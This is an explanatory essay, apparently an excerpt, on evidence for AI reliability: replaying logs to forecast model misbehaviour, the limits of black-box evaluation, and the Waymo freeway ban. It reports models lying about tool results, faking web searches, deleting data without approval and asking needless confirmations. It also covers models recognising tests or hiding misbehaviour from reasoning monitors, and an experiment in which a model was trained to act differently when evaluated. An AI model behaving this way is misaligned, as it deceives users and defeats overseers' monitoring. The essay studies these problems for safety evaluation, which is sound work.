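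With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the published confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that these 1,000 scenarios replace about 120 in summer. The paper omits its proof, and the figures look slightly too high. Without the winter record, a prior that meets all the stated conditions gives a confidence of 83%. The exchange of 1,000 for 120 is therefore best read as an illustration of how little an old record may contribute.

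### Why the benefit levels off

The shop's two models show why a longer old record eventually stops helping. The old model handled 120,000 conversations without a known disclosure of customer data, and the new one handled 80,000. Suppose the engineers are 80% confident, for each model, that the disclosure rate is at most 1 in a million, and 90% confident that the new model is no worse than the old. They want to claim that the new model's rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, derive the least favourable prior for this kind of problem. For the shop it is:

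| Prior probability | Old model's disclosure rate | New model's disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10% | Zero | Just above 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 100,000 | Just above 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | Every conversation | 1 in a million |

The last row drops out at once, because the old model did not disclose data in every conversation. Multiplying each remaining probability by the chance of both clean records gives 0.573, 0.045 and 0.014, so the confidence in the claim is

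0.573 / (0.573 + 0.045 + 0.014) ≈ 91%.

Discarding the old record would give 89%, and pooling the two as if they came from one model would give 96%.

The old model's clean record is good evidence that the two models are not both bad. It is not evidence against a flawless old model followed by a bad new one, because a flawless model would always produce a clean record. Confidence therefore peaks at about 91%, with roughly 220,000 old conversations. It falls to 81% with 1.2 million, because a clean record that long is also evidence against a rate of 1 in a million.

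Salako and colleagues found the same pattern in an example about driverless cars moving to a new city. Confidence peaked at between about 460 and 530 million failure-free miles in the old city, depending on the assumptions, and fell with further miles. It fell because the assessor had not ruled out the strange possibility that the new system may be bad precisely when the old one was excellent. Evidence against that possibility, such as a design shared by both versions, could prevent the decline if the assessor can state it as a further condition on the prior.

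Confidence that a change has made nothing worse also needs support. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have reduced reliability in the past. When only the mix of requests changes, reweighting can also provide support. If each type of request keeps its failure rate and the risky types become rarer, the overall failure rate must fall. If refunds rose from 5% to 30% of the shop's conversations, the overall rate would rise, and the assumption that the change made nothing worse would be false.

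### "Proven in use" in safety standards

Safety standards have long let engineers justify using a component by citing its record elsewhere, an argument called "proven in use". Salako and colleagues explain that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts such a record only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict because a small change seldom ruins reliability, so their method gives the old record partial weight.

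Other standards set numerical conditions:

- In ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, the observed incident rate must be below a limit for the component's risk class. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the strictest limit as 1 per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without an incident.
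- EN 50129, a railway standard, recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for the two highest safety levels, along with records of even minor changes. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, point out that it does not explain these figures. A million hours without a failure gives an upper bound of about 3 failures per million hours.

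A long record of use is weak evidence of reliability under different conditions. The *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, circulated on a system-safety mailing list, would require that the future use have the same relevant statistical properties as the recorded use and that the record be truthful. Bishop (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to the same list, doubts that anyone can easily show that two environments are the same.

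Machine learning makes the requirement for an identical system harder to meet. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software's binary code and the processor chip must be identical to those in the earlier use. Under that rule, the shop could count at most the new model's 80,000 conversations, and not even those if the supplier had altered the model without changing its name.

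## Replaying logged conversations to forecast a new model's failures

Reweighting and partial use of an old record both draw on the old model's behaviour. Before it switched models on day 60, the shop could also have tested the new one directly, by giving it conversations from the log and checking its replies. This is replay. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how well it predicted the behaviour of several OpenAI models. Their version, deployment simulation, has five steps:

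1. Pick user messages at random from the old model's recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a checker for each kind, and count how often it flags the replies. That rate is the forecast.
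5. After release, run the same checkers on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

A demand here is a single reply, or turn, not a whole conversation. Any earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model.

Replay needs no invented test questions, and models seldom recognize it as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

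### How Williams and colleagues tested the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The checkers, which ran on GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a tool.

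Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API through which other businesses use the models. The results therefore describe only part of the models' use.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but one day before anyone on the team inspected the results. After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing the forecasts with, both of which had made replay look better than it was.

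Replay was compared with two other ways of forecasting failure rates. The first used a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used this set to assess new models, but it covered only disallowed content. The second was to assume that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

### Successes and failures

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When a disallowed-content rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Only four of those cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast, where replay got all four right and the prompts got two. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had scored 0% unsafe on the prompts, so they could not show any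 change. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times.

These predictions compare a replay of the old model with a replay of the new one, so any bias that affects both equally cancels out. The size of a change is harder to predict. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, hateful replies rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 turns in real use, but only from 12.2 to 20.2 in replay.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much further off. The table shows a selection for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns.

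| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

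In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast implied that this behaviour would almost disappear. Instead, it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

Overall, replay did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K cases that the checker found in N turns:

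score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better and means that the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse because its poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its successes. Its largest success was forecasting the rise in lying about tools.

Replay came closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most in deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows before release which categories will be in that group, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that the no-change assumption is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. The results support using replay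 to warn of large changes, but give little reason to prefer its exact figures to last month's rates.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success, when Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release and it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. After the release of GPT-5.4, an audit of its real conversations found nothing new. A behaviour that occurred in about 3 of every 100,000 turns would have appeared about 20 times in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new behaviour was that common, but they assume that the audit never misses one that appears at least 10 times. One retrospective discovery of a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that assumption.

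### Why the largest errors occurred

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users have different conversations from the old model's, or because the simulation does not reproduce the live service properly. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues made a further measurement after release, in which they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If F is the original forecast, S is the rate in this second replay and R is the rate in real use, then

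F / R = (F / S) × (S / R).

The model and the simulation are the same in F and S, so F / S reflects only the change in conversations. The model and the kind of conversation are the same in S and R, so S / R reflects only the imperfect simulation.

Suppose the shop's replay forecasts 1.0 failures per 1,000 replies. After the switch, a replay of the new model's own conversations gives 1.5, and the real rate is 1.2. The change in conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5, and the imperfect simulation made it too high by a factor of 1.25. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.2. A forecast can therefore look accurate even when both parts of the method have larger errors.

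For GPT-5.4, imperfect simulation caused the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so imperfect simulation must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or a file may return something different during the replay.

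OpenAI takes this as good news, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. Later results partly support this view. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. The system card also says that OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since making its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 that it could not carry out the fifth step and fairly compare them with the real rates.

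### Variation within one deployment

Rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates under GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and left out GPT-5.4 because its record was too short. In the median category, the rate varied more during a single deployment than between one model and the next. A change of model made more difference only among the categories with the largest movements.

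Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions and other settings during each deployment. Whatever the cause, the "actual" rate depends on when it is measured. For GPT-5.4, that was the second and third weeks after release, so a forecast could be accurate for those weeks but wrong for the next two. The variation also suggests replaying only the most recent conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled from longer periods to get broader coverage and reduce seasonal effects, but now think that recent data might have been better.

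### Simulated tools for coding agents

Conversations with agents are harder to replay because an agent's actions have effects outside the conversation. If a shop replayed a refund conversation with its payment tool connected, the new model could refund the customer a second time. If the shop disconnected the tool, the new model would get an error that the old model didn't get, and might behave differently.

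Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using GPT-5.5 as the new model and GPT-5.4 to imitate the tools. The imitator had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
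- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to guessing. That is evidence of realism, but a judge can miss a difference that still affects how often an agent misbehaves. A more direct check replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and found rates of misaligned behaviour close to those in real use.

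OpenAI has since used the method before releases. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company showed an increase similar in size to the forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 Codex tasks for the next model, Astra. The checker flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are treated as independent, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 30% and 69%.

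Two other findings make the comparison less certain. First, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. The reduction was about the same, at 57%, when OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model showed such awareness, but a model may be aware without writing it down. Second, the checker relies on the models' reasoning to recognise misbehaviour, and OpenAI found in separate tests that less misbehaviour is visible in Astra's reasoning than in earlier models', so some of the reduction could be misbehaviour that the checker missed. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use inside the company, where the tasks differ from customers'.

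### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. The team replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

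The forecasts are better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of their sample had at most two user messages, and that 3% consisted of a single greeting. Replaying the sample still produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the models in the original conversations had never done it. For the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

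Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the checker, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it had the largest effect on detecting concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in an earlier ranking based on invented scenarios, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. But Sheahan and Carroll had real-use data only for OpenAI's models. Since WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

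### What replay misses

Replay stops after one reply, and the logged messages were written in response to the old model, so replay cannot show how users would respond to the new one. If the shop's new model gave vaguer answers about refunds, customers might argue for longer, and the assistant might make its worst mistakes late in the dispute. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. Their estimate of the error from changed conversations includes only the user adaptation that had happened by the third week after release.

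New tools and new uses cause a larger gap. A log recorded before the shop's assistant could change delivery addresses has no conversations in which it changes one, so replaying more of the log would not supply any. Williams and colleagues studied successive GPT-5 models that served broadly the same purposes, and they warn that their results are not evidence about a model that can suddenly do much more. World events, seasons and changes in privacy rules can also make old conversations unrepresentative.

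Some failures are too rare to show up reliably in a replay. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards. If the shop replayed one reply from each of the old model's 120,000 conversations and found no disclosure of customer data, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the disclosure rate at 1 in 40,000 replies, even with a perfect simulation and a checker that missed nothing.

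## Why a log cannot certify uses it never recorded

Replay can reuse only conversations people have already had. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to add the shop's assistant to its website. Most of its customers will ask about deliveries and refunds, as the shop's do, but some will ask how to take their medicines, which nobody has asked the shop's assistant. The pharmacy wants evidence that the assistant is reliable, and the shop offers its log of 200,000 conversations.

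### Two assistants with the same log

An assistant B could respond exactly as the shop's assistant, A, does to every input in the log, but tell anyone who asks about painkillers to double the dose. If the shop had been running B, its log would be the same, so no one could tell from the log which of the two it has. A question about painkillers in the log would rule out B. But any finite log leaves out some inputs, and one could always describe another assistant that responds badly to one of those.

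Since language models vary their replies, B must give each possible reply to a recorded input with the same probability as A. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of A against B after the log = odds before the log × P(log | A) / P(log | B).

The two probabilities are equal, so the log leaves the odds unchanged. Any confidence that the shop has A rather than B must come from other evidence.

The argument depends on three assumptions:

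- The log leaves out some inputs that matter. A program with ten possible inputs, all logged many times, leaves no room for a B. An "input" here includes everything the system can react to, such as its instructions and the documents it retrieves.
- The assessor has no evidence except the log.
- Nothing about the way the system is built makes B impossible.

A log can still be good evidence about inputs it doesn't contain. Customers will word almost all of the shop's next 200,000 conversations in new ways, but if the customers and the system stay the same, the failure rate will probably stay near 1.25 per 1,000, because the log is a large sample of the same traffic. B could differ from A only on kinds of conversation that are rare at the shop, and the difference becomes serious when one of those kinds is common at the pharmacy.

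### Formal versions of the argument

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate can be in this situation. The paper is about tests before release, but the calculation also applies to a log. A hidden condition, called a trigger, sets off unsafe behaviour. A safe and an unsafe system respond identically without the trigger and always differently with it. The trigger occurs in at most a share ε of the inputs the evaluator sees and at least a share δ of the inputs in the new use. L is the additional loss per triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

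An evaluator who sees m random inputs has at least a (1 − ε)^m chance of never seeing the trigger. In that case, the evaluator must give the same estimate for a safe system, whose extra risk is zero, and an unsafe one, whose extra risk is δL. Whatever the estimate, its errors for the two systems add up to at least δL. For at least one of them, the expected error is therefore no smaller than

(δL / 2) × (1 − ε)^m.

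Srivastava's published bound is half as large, so it is correct but looser than necessary. Suppose the trigger occurs in one in a million of the shop's conversations but in 10% of the pharmacy's, and the unsafe assistant always fails on it. Then, for one of the two assistants, any method of estimating the pharmacy's failure rate from the shop's log would be off by at least 41 failures per 1,000 conversations on average.

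The result is much weaker for testers who choose their own inputs. With the same figures, Srivastava's bound for them is about one failure in 5 million, too few to matter much to a pharmacy. The proof places triggers at random among all possible inputs, so on average they are as rare in the new use as in the tests. Srivastava makes them common in the new use but almost impossible for testers to find by assuming that someone in the new setting holds a cryptographic secret that sets off the behaviour. That could describe sabotage, but not an assistant that is simply bad at questions about medicines, because a tester who thought to ask about painkillers would quickly expose the problem.

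Srivastava also calculates how many samples an evaluator with access to the model's internal workings would need. But this evaluator may also draw samples from the new use, so the calculation doesn't show how to approve a use without any evidence from it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether tests can establish that a language model has the aims its developers intended. They can do so only if no model with different aims would produce the same distribution of results. Santos-Grueiro assumes that a model's behaviour can depend on any signal associated with testing, such as the style of the prompts, so a model that behaves well under those tests may behave badly elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only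 implied it. This one constructed example shows that such models are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

A service log has an advantage over tests here because it records real use, but a model can react in the same way to anything that distinguishes the shop from the pharmacy. The assistant receives the shop's instructions with every conversation, and it might answer even a familiar refund question differently under the pharmacy's instructions. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. Santos-Grueiro's argument covers ordinary fragility as well as strategic behaviour, because tests alone can't distinguish the two.

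Both papers prove that a bad system could fit the evidence, but neither estimates how likely that is. Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests can still reveal failures and put bounds on how often they occur under the conditions tested.

### How much a log can miss

If a condition occurs once in a million conversations, the probability that it never appears in 200,000 is

(1 − 0.000001)^200,000 ≈ 0.82.

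The shop would need about 3 million conversations, or four years of logging, for a 95% chance of recording it even once.

One such condition matters little to the shop, since it would cause less than one failure a year even if the assistant always failed on it. But there may be many. If there were 1,000, each occurring once in a million conversations, the log would contain about 181 of them and miss about 819. The log would still give a fair estimate of the shop's overall failure rate, because the rare conditions that appeared would represent those that didn't. But it would contain no example of the assistant handling any of the missing conditions.

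An analyst can estimate how much of the shop's traffic involves conditions missing from the log. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing. It divides the number of conditions that appear exactly once by the total number of conversations. In this example, about 164 conditions would appear once, and 164 / 200,000 is 0.08%, which matches the true share of the 819 missing conditions. This estimate applies only to the shop, and the missing conditions could be far more common at the pharmacy.

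Suppose that questions about medicines make up 10% of the pharmacy's conversations, and that the other 90% fail at the shop's rate of 1.25 per 1,000. The lowest and highest possible overall rates are

lowest: 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 1.1 per 1,000

highest: 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 1,000 ≈ 101 per 1,000.

A shop log ten times as long would make the 1.25 more precise, but the range would still be 100 per 1,000 wide. Only evidence about medicine questions can justify a lower maximum, even though nobody expects the assistant to fail on all of them.

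### Attackers, higher stakes and unseen consequences

A failure rate is an average over the requests that customers make, but an attacker looks for the request most likely to cause a failure and repeats it. Suppose one odd phrase makes the assistant disclose another customer's data half the time, and ordinary customers use it once in 100 million conversations. The log has only a 0.2% chance of containing the phrase, and ordinary use would cause a disclosure about once in 200 million conversations. An attacker who found the phrase could cause about 50 disclosures with 100 messages. Logged attacks are only a partial guide to future ones, because attackers change their methods when one fails.

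The same error can also do more harm in another setting. If the assistant gets a number wrong in one conversation in 1,000, and each mistake about a refund or delivery costs the shop $20, the average cost is 2 cents per conversation. At the pharmacy, the number might be a dose. If each mistake there cost $20,000 on average, the same error rate would cost $20 per conversation, and the pharmacy would need a rate of one in a million to match the shop's expected loss. By the rule of three, showing that rate would take 3 million relevant conversations without an error. The shop's labels may also be wrong for the pharmacy, because the shop's checker may have passed vague answers that the pharmacy would count as failures.

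A provider often can't see what customers do with an output. Two businesses might ask a model to summarise the same invoice. At one, an employee reads the summary before paying, while the other feeds it straight into software that issues the payment. The provider's log entries look the same, but an error is far more likely to cause a loss at the second business. If customers run a downloadable model on their own machines, its developer may receive no log at all, in which case only the customers can supply records of what happened.

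### The comparison with medicines, aircraft and drivers

Regulators approve medicines after trials on a limited number of people, and aircraft after a limited number of test flights. Examiners license drivers after a road test that often lasts less than an hour. None of these tests can cover every future case, so holding AI systems to a stricter standard may seem unfair.

This objection is right that approval doesn't require certainty. Driving examiners sensibly ignore the possibility that a learner who drives perfectly throughout the test would swerve at the first sight of a purple lorry. They can do so because they know a great deal about people, including how drivers who passed similar tests went on to drive. Engineers likewise understand the physics of a wing well enough to calculate its response to loads that no test flight produced. Researchers have little comparable knowledge about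 language models, and even the format of a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy.

Approvals in these fields are also narrower than the objection implies. Regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions and doses, and an aircraft for flight within weight and speed limits. They can withdraw either approval.

Other fields also have rules for changed systems. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention "substantial equivalence", which the US Food and Drug Administration uses to compare a new medical device with an existing one, and the transport principle that a new system should be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. They object that these rules don't specify how much weight to give a belief in equivalence relative to new evidence. The rules are therefore precedents for approving a system on limited evidence, but they don't provide a way to calculate how far a log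 can support a new use.

### What can justify a new use

Knowing how a system works can rule out some versions of B. If the small program between the shop's assistant and its customer database works as intended, the assistant cannot retrieve other customers' records, however an attacker words the request. The same is true at the pharmacy if it installs the same program and gives the assistant no other route to the data, but this does not show that the assistant's advice on doses is reliable.

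The pharmacy can get that evidence by testing the assistant on medicine questions, or it can limit what the assistant may answer. The table shows how each would affect the range of 1.1 to 101.

| Evidence or limit | Possible failures per 1,000 conversations | Main assumption beyond the shop's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's log alone | 1.1 to 101 | None |
| 300 medicine questions answered without a failure | 1.1 to 2.1, with 95% confidence | The questions are a random sample of what customers will ask |
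| A filter that sends 95% of medicine questions to a pharmacist | 1.1 to 6.1 | The filter keeps catching 95% |

The 300 tests put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for medicine questions. Since these are a tenth of the traffic, they add at most 1 failure per 1,000 conversations overall. No number of further shop conversations could establish this bound. The filter limits failures even if the assistant knows nothing about medicines, because only 0.5% of all conversations would be medicine questions that get past it. Other limits reduce the harm rather than the number of failures. For example, a payment tool that rejects refunds above $50 caps the cost of each mistaken refund.

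In a staged release, the pharmacy would start with one branch and have staff read every conversation about medicines. If the assistant gave dangerous advice on one medicine question in 100, it would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in the first 300. If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance would be 3%. A staged release usually exposes common failures while few customers are at risk, but it can easily miss rare ones.

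Continued monitoring can catch some of the remaining failures if the checker recognises them, but only after they have happened. It is therefore a good reason to approve a use when the pharmacy can still reverse or contain the harm.

With this evidence, the pharmacy could, for example, approve one version of the assistant to handle questions about orders at ten branches for six months, while a pharmacist answers questions about medicines. The approval would lapse if anyone changed the model or its instructions, or if failures exceeded 3 per 1,000. The pharmacy can check each of these conditions, whereas a guarantee that the assistant is "safe for pharmacies" would have to cover customers, attacks and future versions that nobody has seen.

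### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, so outsiders can check what kinds of driving its very long record covers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
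|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts the crashes that it must report to the US road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. The human rates come from police records and official mileage estimates. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The figure for serious crashes is less precise because it is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

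According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes overall. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a longer period and leave out minor crashes. The earlier result still shows that a good overall rate can hide a worse one in a particular place.

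Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too few freeway miles. The cities it covers get no appreciable snow. Snow is one of Srivastava's examples of a trigger, since a driver in a snowy region may meet it on nearly every trip even though the tests hardly included it. The comparison also combines all software versions and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo considers it too small to compare death rates separately. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

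Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument that combines a description of the system with test methods and results. Waymo uses the crash record only afterward, to check the process.

In November 2025, Waymo added a new use, carrying passengers on California's freeways without a driver, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, then recalled nearly 3,900 cars and resumed the rides in July. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall notice described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones.

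The repair didn't solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

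The ban is consistent with the crash figures, which exclude freeways. Even on a city street, entering a closure without hitting anything would not have counted as a crash. An analyst would need a requirement about closures to record the incursions as failures. Calculating a rate would also take the number of closures the cars encountered, which the news reports don't give, so outsiders can't tell whether incursions became rarer after the repair.

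Closures were already a recorded condition by November, because the incidents in spring had exposed the problem. But the earlier record could not show whether the repaired software would handle the next closure. Other rare conditions have caused trouble too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a recall in December 2025 after cars passed school buses with their stop signs extended, and suspensions of service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Such conditions account for few miles, so a car can handle them badly without much effect on its overall crash rate.

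The approval worked as a limited approval should. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and the regulator could withdraw permission for freeways while rides on city streets continued. To regain that permission, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. But the regulator learned that the repair was inadequate only after cars had driven into places where people work.

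### Whether a record would reveal a higher risk

AI developers face a harder problem when they argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because there are no past catastrophes to count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One of its supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is the problem of assistant B. Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

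A clean record is evidence of low risk only if the record would probably look worse were the risk high. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and monitoring would expose a dangerous model 90% of the time. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If monitoring would expose a dangerous model only 20% of the time, a clean record reduces the chance that the model is dangerous only to 17%. An equally clean record would reduce it further if the monitoring were more likely to expose a dangerous model.

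Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

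Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not measure the risk independently. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

Other evidence supports their doubt about detection. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can tell, and may understand how the company monitors them better than it believes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers for dangerous chemical and biological content went unnoticed for eleven months.

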